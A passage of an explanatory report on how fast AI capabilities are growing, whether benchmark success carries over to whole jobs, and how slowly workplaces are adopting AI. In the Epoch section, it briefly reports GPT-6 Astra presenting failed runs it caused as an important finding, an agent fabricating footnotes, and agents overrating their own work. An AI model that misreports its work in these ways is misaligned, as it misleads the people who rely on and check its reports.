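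Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean some of the acceleration isn't real, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

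*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, the pace without AI's help would have been 1.2 times what it was before. AI would therefore have multiplied the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast. If the pace instead rose by a factor of 1.4, METR's lower estimate, the same calculation gives 1.3.

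The comparison period was already fast. Ho and colleagues found that leading models' ability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. If the two indexes are comparable, Anthropic's pace in late 2026 would be nearly four times the rate before April 2024. Such accelerations warrant some caution, because Ho and colleagues' method also detected one 38% of the time in artificial data that had none.

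Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to report its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. Faster progress on such tasks could let AI handle the clerk's invoices sooner without making it much better at arguing with suppliers.

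Even a modest version of the finding casts doubt on the assumption that compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues said their model would stop holding once AI contributed enough to research, and that may have started to happen at Anthropic.

### Limits on further growth in compute

Developers can still afford larger training runs. At the 2023 price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, 10²⁶ FLOP cost $250 million, and chips have become cheaper since. A run a hundred times as large would cost $25 billion at the same price, more than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on all its research compute in 2026. Developers could therefore scale up from most of the Claude models, but not by the factor of 100,000 or more that the higher estimates of the requirement imply. At Whitfill and colleagues' slope, a hundredfold increase in training compute would multiply the time horizon by about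 eight if algorithms didn't change.

A developer also has to divide its chips between training, experiments and serving customers. If most leading models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a chip shortage may slow progress by reducing the number of experiments long before it limits the size of a training run.

Growth in the total supply of compute will probably slow. OpenAI's projections imply this for the end of the decade, and Whitfill and colleagues cite Edelman and Ho's argument that growth will slow because data centres are taking longer to build. Mertens and colleagues add that ever larger investments may become unaffordable, and that physical limits are making chips harder to improve. They also cite signs that algorithmic progress is slowing, but METR's later estimate for Anthropic contradicts this.

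Developers may also choose to hold back. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures of this kind but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that a loss limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and that they could use the wait to look for better training methods. Pachocki thinks AI could help discover a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027.

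## Whether success on tasks carries over to whole jobs

Most of these measurements come from single tasks with clear instructions. A model could pass nearly every task in the accounts clerk's job description and still be unable to replace the clerk. The gap between doing the tasks and doing the job depends heavily on the test. By early 2026, one model had roughly matched professionals on OpenAI's test of office tasks, but it did acceptable work on only one in forty freelance projects.

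### What a list of tasks leaves out

To test a model on the clerk's work, someone has to choose a problem, collect the files and write instructions, for example to reconcile a supplier's statement with the ledger using the attached delivery notes. This leaves out part of the job, because at work the clerk would first have to notice that the statement looked wrong, remember that the warehouse keeps its delivery notes in a separate folder, and decide to deal with this supplier before six others with smaller discrepancies.

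Deciding what to do can be the hardest part of a job, and test writers tend to leave it out because it often has no single right answer. It is also hard to separate from the rest of the work. If AI processes all the invoices and the clerk only handles disputes, the clerk no longer learns suppliers' habits by seeing their invoices every week, and has to read up on each dispute before handling it. A model that does 90% of the tasks might therefore save much less than 90% of the time.

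In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026), Brand and Burnham reviewed three tests of paid digital work. They expected AI systems with higher scores to be more useful in practice. But they didn't think even high scores would show that AI could do all the work of a profession, because the tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained.

### How errors compound

Real work also links tasks together, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a piece of work has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, the chance of no mistakes is

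pⁿ

Suppose closing the month's accounts takes 50 steps, and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. The chance that it gets all 50 right is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. With 200 steps, the chance is below 2%.

People make mistakes at this rate too, but they catch many of them. If a model notices a fraction d of its mistakes and successfully repairs a fraction r of those, its accuracy per step becomes

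q = p + (1 − p) × d × r

With d at 80% and r at 90%, q is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 99.44%. The chance of getting all 50 steps right then rises from 36% to 76%.

| Accuracy per step | Repairs mistakes? | 50 steps right | 200 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | no | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | no | 61% | 13% |
| 98% | yes | 76% | 33% |
| 99% | yes | 87% | 57% |

In this example, learning to repair mistakes helps more than halving the number of mistakes. But repair only works on steps that the model can undo. If 5 of the 50 steps are payments that the firm can't get back, the success rate falls from 76% to 70%, and the remaining failures include the most expensive ones.

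The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. A model that misapplies a tax rule will get every affected invoice wrong, and it may make the same error when it checks its work. If mistakes cluster like this, more months will be free of mistakes than the formula implies, but the months with mistakes will have more of them.

The same reasoning helps with interpreting METR's time horizons, which come from timing skilled people on each task and fitting a curve to each model's results. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same for every hour of human work, the horizon at success rate s is

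horizon at s = (horizon at 50%) × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours and a 99% horizon of seven minutes. On this assumption, the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR had reported by May 2026 corresponds to a 50% horizon of nearly ten hours, compared with about 50 minutes for the best model when METR introduced the measure in March 2025. For an employer who wants payments to be right 99% of the time, the horizon would still be only minutes, unless something else catches the mistakes.

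### Tests that resemble paid work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, tests models on tasks drawn from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The model gets a request and any files it needs, and produces something like a spreadsheet or a legal memo. Other professionals compare this with a person's version without knowing which is which. At release, the best model matched or beat the person a little under half the time. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, but AI's effect on the economy remained small.

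Mercor's APEX tests concentrate on professional services. In APEX-Agents, an AI agent has to find what it needs among a simulated company's files and use several programs, so the test supplies less of the context. In January 2026, the best agent completed about a quarter of the tasks on the first attempt. On Mercor's later accounting test, described earlier, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the experts' criteria. This isn't directly comparable with the share of tasks completed, because missing one criterion might be enough to fail a task. If a model met each of a task's ten criteria 56.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 0.3% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because success on one criterion tends to go with success on others.

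Software tests usually run the code to see if it works. For FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, uses a standard closer to what a job requires, which is whether the project's maintainer would merge the change. Code can pass every automatic test and still duplicate something that already exists or make later changes harder. Similarly, a clerk can make a ledger entry that balances but put it in an account where the auditor won't find it.

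The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects that freelancers have already done for money. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together, the projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good.

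| Test | What counts as success | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert rates the work as good as a person's, or better | just under half (September 2025) | parity or better (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | The agent completes the task at the first attempt | about a quarter (January 2026) | none given |
| Remote Labor Index | Judges rate the project as good as a professional's, or better | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

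GPT-5.2, the model that reached parity on GDPval, automated only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. The results differ partly because many of the index's freelance projects need 3D models, video or audio, which require good eyesight or hearing and control of complicated software. The clerk's job requires none of this, so the index probably understates how well AI could do it.

In another way, the index is too easy. Clients hire freelancers for work they can describe in a brief and hand over to a stranger. Companies tend to keep employees for work that is harder to hand over. So an AI that scored 100% could still struggle in a job where nobody writes the brief.

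### What goes wrong on freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues analysed the failures in 2025 and found that the most common problem was work below professional standard, in 45.6% of cases. In 35.7% of cases, the work was incomplete or malformed. By July 2026 the faults were often subtler. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project to redesign an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone were so crude that a client would probably have rejected it.

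These failures don't seem to come mainly from errors compounding over time. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results. If the risk of failure were constant per hour, a 16% success rate at that length would imply 73% on a two-hour project and 0.2% on a 40-hour one. But the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, and concluded that time horizons fit this range of work poorly. Current models finish some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours, but can't do some quick jobs at all, such as transcribing music.

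So a time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't directly give a date for automating remote work in general. It may still be a reasonable guide within one kind of work, where longer projects mostly involve more of the same steps.

The July results also provide evidence about whether AI can notice its own mistakes. Agents usually overrated their work, so the researchers gave each one a separate AI critic that opened the files, took screenshots and compared the result with the brief. The agent revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. This improved the results, though the researchers don't say by how much.

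But when the researchers tried an AI judge in place of the human ones, it was much too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. Even if those included every project the humans accepted, about 65% of the projects the AI judge accepted weren't good enough. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was at least 56%. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was badly malformed. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, which takes the same software skills that AI workers lack. An AI critic can therefore fix many mistakes and still miss the kinds that the worker is most likely to make.

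Each acceptable result from Fable 5 could cost up to about $950, while the projects were worth about $600 each on average. The $950 figure assumes that every attempt used its full $150 budget and that 15.8% succeeded ($150 / 0.158). Most attempts used less, so the real cost was lower. A client would also have to pay someone to check the results, since only about one in six was acceptable.

### Epoch's attempts to automate its own work

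Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do, which is closer to employment than a freelance commission. Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to get AI to do three parts of his job in February 2026 and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. All three attempts failed:

- Claude Code built a working copy of the interactive website for *GATE*, the economic model described earlier. Many of its predictions were wrong, and it lacked some features of the original.
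- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in total, Ho would still rather have rewritten it from scratch.
- Two agents tried to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack. Claude struggled to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas copied it but made up the footnotes, and at one point held the cursor over the button that would have sent the article to over ten thousand subscribers.

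Ho gave AI a 10% chance of building the website by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. For writing the article, he gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the start of 2029. For the move to Substack, he gave it a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. He found writing the article easier than building the website but expected AI to take longer to learn to do it, partly because good writing is harder to measure and so harder to train for.

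Even so, Ho doesn't expect to lose his job in 2029, because the job would change. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions. Even if Claude gets better at writing them, the staff will still have to understand the questions well enough to ask good follow-ups during the recording. Ho thinks such bottlenecks can keep shifting for a surprisingly long time, and that people who predict when a job will be automated by looking at a single skill will usually be too early.

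Epoch AI ran a larger version of the experiment in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of the organisation's work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no help.

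Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automating the work. The criteria the models met may have been the easy ones, and staff would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at work that depended on judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics, but it still crammed too much into one chart.

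GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake while running an experiment on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Getting every other step right would not have made the report correct, and a reader who trusted it would have been misled. A model's ability to repair its errors doesn't help in cases like this, because the model didn't recognise that it had made one.

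The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability. OpenAI promises "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in a heading on its launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model could produce a polished document and still fail Epoch AI's test if the document rested on a badly designed experiment.

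Eleven tasks at a research organisation are a small sample, and most office jobs involve less open-ended judgement than these tasks do. The test was also stricter than a real job in one respect, because a new employee can ask a colleague what a chart is for. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average score will understate how much of the work it can do.

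### Agents that run errands

Cotra described a similar gap in 2025, when she said that despite fast progress in programming, she still had no assistant she would use to book a flight. Ho's failed attempt to publish an article suggests that the gap remained in February 2026. He cites a finding that METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to three minutes. These shorter horizons were growing at about the same rate as the main ones, roughly two doublings a year. A 40-fold increase takes 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold increase takes 6.6, so agents that use a screen were about three years behind agents that write code.

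Agents released later in 2026 were much better. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra could fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long tasks on a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Agents have also improved quickly at games they play by clicking on a screen. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the card game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty they still won at most 20% of games, compared with about 85% for top human players.

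Cotra's observation is therefore out of date if it means that agents can't do errands. But an agent's mistakes can be harder to catch in errands than in programming. A programmer whose agent fails a quarter of the time can run the tests and try again, while a traveller may not discover that the agent booked the wrong date until they get to the airport.

### Whether the gap closes or moves

Some people think these gaps are only delays, and that a model that does well on tidy tasks will soon do well on messy ones. In their view, a low score on a realistic test shows only how new the test is. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, responded to the July results by betting that AI's economically useful abilities are growing faster than people's advantages over it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at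 most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how far success on whole freelance projects lags behind success on tasks. The log-odds of the best automration rate rose by about 2 in the eight months between October 2025 and July 2026. If that continued, the rate would reach 50% in early 2027 and 90% in late 2027. AI had matched experts on GDPval's tasks by early 2026, so the freelance projects would be a year or more behind. Progress will probably be slower than this, because the July agents also had better tools, large budgets and the AI critic. If half the gain came from these one-off changes, the rate would reach 50% in late summer 2027.

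Others think each test leaves out something employers pay for, so when AI masters one test, the gap appears in the next. Ho's experience of shifting bottlenecks fits this view. So does the muted economic effect of GDPval parity, though slow adoption could explain that effect equally well. Mollick's definition of AGI also leaves out dealing with other people, and he notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

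Low scores on new tests are weaker evidence than they appear. On November 2, Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) introduced a test of professional work in *GDPx*, and the best model scored 12%. They chose valuable fields such as chip design, finance and law, and wanted a test at the limit of what models can do, so a low score was partly the aim. Later that month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. They also object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, as they say OpenAI did for GDPval, because for many tasks the best models already cost more than the work is worth.

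Epoch AI's tests are better evidence that something is missing, because they used work its staff were doing anyway. Models did well when someone had defined the task and badly when they had to decide what was worth doing, which tests with supplied instructions don't measure. But the chart-making task shows that models can quickly become able to do ordinary work they used to fail at, and these results give no reason to think that their judgement will never improve.

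For well-specified work, the evidence fits a delay better, though one of a year or more rather than the few months optimists sometimes suggest. For the rest of a job, the tests are not yet strong evidence either way, because they all end when the model submits its work. A better experiment would keep an agent in an accounts department for six months, let it choose its own priorities and count how often staff had to correct it. If corrections became rarer as it learned the firm's suppliers and habits, the case that tests leave out something essential would be much weaker.

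## How long adoption is taking so far

An adoption lag is the time between when an AI system first did a chosen task to the required standard and when workplaces reached a chosen level of use. Experiments at Epoch AI suggest that AI may not yet be able to do whole remote jobs to that standard. For now, lags can be measured only for single tasks, and mostly for assistance rather than automation.

### The lag depends on the level of use

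When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could already draft emails and summarise documents well enough for many offices. In 2023, when the polling company Gallup began asking US employees about AI, 21% used it at work at least occasionally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and by autumn 2025 nearly half used it at least a few times a year. The share reached 52% in the second quarter of 2026, as Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. By this measure, AI took between three and three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to reach half of US employees.

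Regular use is taking longer. In August 2025, 23% of employees used AI at least a few times a week and 10% used it daily, as Kemp found in *AI Use at Work Rises*. A year later, Gallup put the figures at 32% and 16%. If both keep following the S-shaped curve described earlier, on which log-odds rise steadily, daily use will reach half of employees after another

ln(0.84/0.16) / [ln(0.16/0.84) − ln(0.10/0.90)] ≈ 3.1 years

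| Half of US employees use AI at work | Date | Years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| at least a few times a year | between late 2025 and mid-2026 | 3 to 3.5 |
| at least a few times a week | spring 2028 (projected) | 5.4 |
| every day | autumn 2029 (projected) | 6.8 |

The projections are based on a single year of growth, and rounding in the published percentages could move the last date by more than six months. Even daily use can involve very little automation. An accounts clerk who asks a chatbot one question each morning counts as a daily user, even if they still type in every invoice themselves.

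### Programming, support, translation and scans

People in technology took up AI faster than most. In the August 2025 survey, 76% of employees in technology or information systems used it at work. That was two years and five months after the March 2023 release of GPT-4, which could already write short, routine pieces of code. But the lag is counted from when models could first do a task, so it differs between tasks. If models could often do months of easily checked software work by 2026, as Redwood Research thought, the lag for that work has hardly begun.

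The first routine use of AI in customer support is easier to date than widespread use. Companies use Anthropic's API to build Claude into their own software. *Learning curves*, a March report (Anthropic, 2026), notes that customer service work, such as help with payments and billing, is common among the tasks they automate this way. The first Claude model came out in March 2023, so some companies were running this work with little human involvement within three years. API traffic from one AI developer doesn't measure how many queries people still answer, so it can't be used to date when AI handles half of them.

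For translation, it is harder to say when the technology became good enough and when people adopted it. Free websites could convey the gist of a foreign menu long before they could produce a contract that a lawyer would accept. Much of the text that people put through these websites would never have gone to a paid translator, so use can be very high while translators keep most of their work.

With medical scans, it is easy to measure the adoption delay from too early a date. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting the image. More than eight years later, hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. But retina photographs are one narrow kind of image, and radiologists do much besides reading images. It isn't clear that AI can do most of their job to the required standard,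 so part of the delay may be because AI can't yet do the work.

The same problem affects office work in general. AI matched professionals on OpenAI's GDPval tasks only in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out. An employer that still gives such tasks to people a year later has therefore lagged by only about a year so far, however long it eventually takes to switch. Even the best models still get the clerk's month-end accounts partly wrong, so the adoption lag for that work has probably not begun.

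Adoption can also be slow inside a firm that already has a system and has seen it work. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) describes an airline that built software to plan crews, aircraft and passengers together. Its controllers took 18 months to go from accepting half of the software's recommendations to accepting almost all of them, and the airline then failed to extend it across its network. This is one anecdote from a former Google executive who worked on the project, and the software wasn't a language model.

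### Why surveys of use disagree

Late-2026 estimates of AI use at work range from 6% to 89%, mostly because they measure different things. Gallup counts anyone who uses any kind of AI a few times a year. The Real-Time Population Survey measures the use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, among adults aged 18 to 64. In that survey, 45.2% of workers used it for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% in November 2025 (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*).

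In the same survey, workers used generative AI for an estimated 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. In a 40-hour week, 6.3% is about two and a half hours averaged over all workers, or five and a half hours per AI user. Work that took 6.3 hours with AI would therefore have taken 8.5 hours without it, so AI cut the time by about a quarter. These are workers' own estimates, and people may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI.

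Employees can also use AI that their employer never introduced. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of employees told Gallup that they used AI, while 47% said their organisation had integrated AI tools and one in five didn't know whether it had.

Estimates for firms differ even more. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* reports that 89% of organisations use it somewhere. That figure comes from a review, commissioned by a technology company, of evidence from around the world. Surveys that count every firm once cover mostly small businesses, while surveys of business leaders tend to reach larger organisations, which can answer yes if just one team uses a chatbot.

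| What the survey counts | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that use AI anywhere | 89% | The Productivity Institute |
| US employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
| Organisations that have got beyond pilot projects | 46% | The Productivity Institute |
| US workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 45.2% | Nordqvist |
| Organisations with any effect on operating profit | 37% | Loran, from McKinsey |
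| Organisations that have changed how work is done | 25% | The Productivity Institute |
| US employees who use AI daily | 16% | Gallup |
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% | Nordqvist |
| Organisations that get at least 5% of profits from AI | 6% | The Productivity Institute |

The rows on work hours and on changes to how work is done are the most informative for a dispute about automation, and the figures in both are low. The institute also found that most workers use AI for no more than one or two hours a week. The average is higher, at two and a half hours, because a few heavy users, many of them probably programmers, raise it.

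Profit is a poor measure of adoption. When a clerk at a building supplies firm saves an hour, profit doesn't rise unless the firm does more business or pays fewer people. If every competitor saves the same hour, the firms may have to pass the gain on to customers as lower prices. A technology could then spread everywhere and raise productivity without raising most firms' profits.

### What models could do and what people use them for

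Anthropic's study of AI's labour market impacts, from early 2026, compares potential with actual use for each occupation. The estimate of potential comes from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, who scored tasks in the O\*NET catalogue:

- 1 if a language model alone could make the task at least twice as fast
- 0.5 if it would also need extra software
- 0 otherwise

Computer and mathematical occupations score 94% on average, and office and administrative ones, which include accounts clerks, score 90%.

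To estimate actual use, Anthropic looked at which tasks people bring to Claude at work. A task counts as covered if it appears often enough. It gets full weight if people mostly automate it and half weight if Claude only assists them. Anthropic then averages the tasks by how much of the job's time each takes. Suppose companies automate invoice matching through Claude and it takes half of a clerk's week, while people use Claude as an assistant for letters to suppliers, which take another 30%. Coverage for clerks would be

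0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 65%

By this measure, Claude covered 33% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations. Coverage was 75% for computer programmers, the highest of any occupation, and 67% for data entry keyers, whose work resembles part of the clerk's. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage.

The gap between 94% and 33% overstates how much adoption is still to come, because the two figures use different scales. If people used Claude to assist with every task in an occupation but automated none of them, coverage would be only 50%. Coverage also leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini.

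Other features of the method make the gap between potential and actual use look too small. A task counts as covered if somebody does it with Claude fairly often, so a figure of 75% for programmers doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of programming. In the example above, most clerks might work at firms that have never used AI. The potential scores also reflect what language models could do in early 2023, and models have improved a lot since then.

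The scores that Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks in 2023 were a good guide to where people would use AI. Of the tasks Anthropic observed, they had rated 97% as feasible to speed up. The scores were less useful for predicting when people would start using AI for a task. For instance, authorising repeat prescriptions got the top score, but Anthropic hadn't seen Claude do it. Legal limits, awkward software and the need for human checks may all delay the use of AI for such tasks.

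According to Anthropic's March report, Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs, a figure that barely changed between November 2025 and February 2026. Nearly all the tasks people brought to Claude in February had appeared in earlier data, so use was growing more because more people were doing familiar tasks than because people were finding new kinds. The shares of API traffic for two automated uses, sales outreach and monitoring financial markets, at least doubled in three months. But automation as a share of all API traffic fell sharply over the same period, so the data don't show a simple move from assistance to automation.

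Part of the lag may be the time people take to learn to use AI well. People who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, the difference shrank to about 3 points. Anthropic used Claude to judge which conversations succeeded. People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude before six months, which would make experience look more valuable than it is.

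### Compared with computers and the internet

Measured by how many people have tried it, generative AI has spread faster than earlier office technologies. Nearly 40% of US adults under 65 were using it by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Fruits and Stout (2026) say in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that this was a higher share than personal computers and the internet had reached at comparable stages. Liu and Webber (2026) report in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* that more than half of working-age Americans had used it by August 2025, and that more of them used it outside work than at work.

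This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much faster AI is being adopted. A household that bought a computer in the 1980s spent a lot of money on it and probably used it a good deal, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Michael Webb's figure of about 30 years for information technology to reach 50% adoption is also measured from 1971, well before most people could buy a personal computer. AI adoption would look slower too if it were measured from the first neural networks that businesses found useful.

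The easy part of the spread may also be over. Claude use per person has been evening out across US states, but more slowly than before. Anthropic had estimated that states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years, and its March report raised that to five to nine. The gap between countries widened slightly, with the 20 countries that use Claude most per person rising from 45% to 48% of the population-adjusted total.

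### White-collar jobs that employers didn't create

If AI were replacing office workers in large numbers, the effect should be visible in employment data. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. By the study's definition, the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. It would have had 33.4 million if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were hiring fewer people, not laying more off.

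They named AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The other two fit the dates better, at least for the start of the decline. In April 2023, GPT-4 was a month old and only about a fifth of employees used AI at work even occasionally. AI could still have deepened the decline later.

The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, 4.5% of the expected total, also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If underlying job growth had slowed by about two thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would explain the whole shortfall.

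The study's data on job advertisements are better evidence, because they compare industries. Where AI use was widespread, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. If that average was 30%, for example, the share would have been between 27.6% and 29.1%. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. The drop is small, and some industries that use a lot of AI, such as software, also hired unusually heavily in 2021 and 2022. Firms that hired too many juniors then would need fewer now even without AI.

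### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from a study of ADP payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford. Tawil reports that they found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers since ChatGPT came out. Older workers and less exposed occupations showed no such fall.

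Anthropic looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households. Each month, about 2% of young workers started a job in an occupation with no exposure to AI, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the drop was 14% compared with 2022, which was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no drop.

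Two data sources that agree make a chance result less likely, but they don't identify the cause. Employers who want to cut costs often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which affects young people most, whatever the reason for the cuts. Some young people may also have stayed in their existing jobs, found work in other occupations or gone back to college.

Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest coverage and among workers with none, and found no clear difference in how the two rates had changed since late 2022. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's rate from 3% to 6% would have been visible. But the figures may miss people who leave university and never find a first job, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in.

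Broader studies have mostly found little effect. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings compared the mix of occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. They concluded that the mix had already been shifting beforehand, according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI*. Edlich and Slok (2026) followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. Real wages grew more slowly in occupations where people used Claude more, but there was no detectable change in employment.

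Slower wage growth might mean that AI makes some skills less scarce, or it might have nothing to do with AI. According to Anthropic's figures, workers in the most exposed occupations earned 47% more than unexposed workers before ChatGPT. Low-paid workers in general got unusually large raises after the pandemic, and any comparison of wage growth between high-paid and low-paid occupations would reflect those raises.

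The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers. A 16% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.3%, which would be hard to detect in a study of the whole workforce. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, takes roughly this view, concluding that AI has had a small overall effect and may be partly responsible for graduates' difficulties. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* is more sceptical and considers claims of harm to particular groups premature.

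The small overall effect is hard to reconcile with the view that AI could already replace a large share of office staff in 2025 and that employers would quickly use it to do so. The effect is much weaker evidence about 2027, because almost all of these data predate models that matched professionals on even well-specified tasks.

### Productivity

If workers used the 2.2% of their time that AI saves as productively as the rest, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher than without AI. That averages 0.6% a year over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to May 2026. The true effect is probably smaller, since people spend some of the saved time on breaks or less important work.

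An effect of this size is hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes. US productivity growth has picked up, but Carollo and colleagues think the increase mostly predates generative AI. The economist Jason Furman takes a similar view in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He sees the beginnings of higher productivity "if you squint", but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

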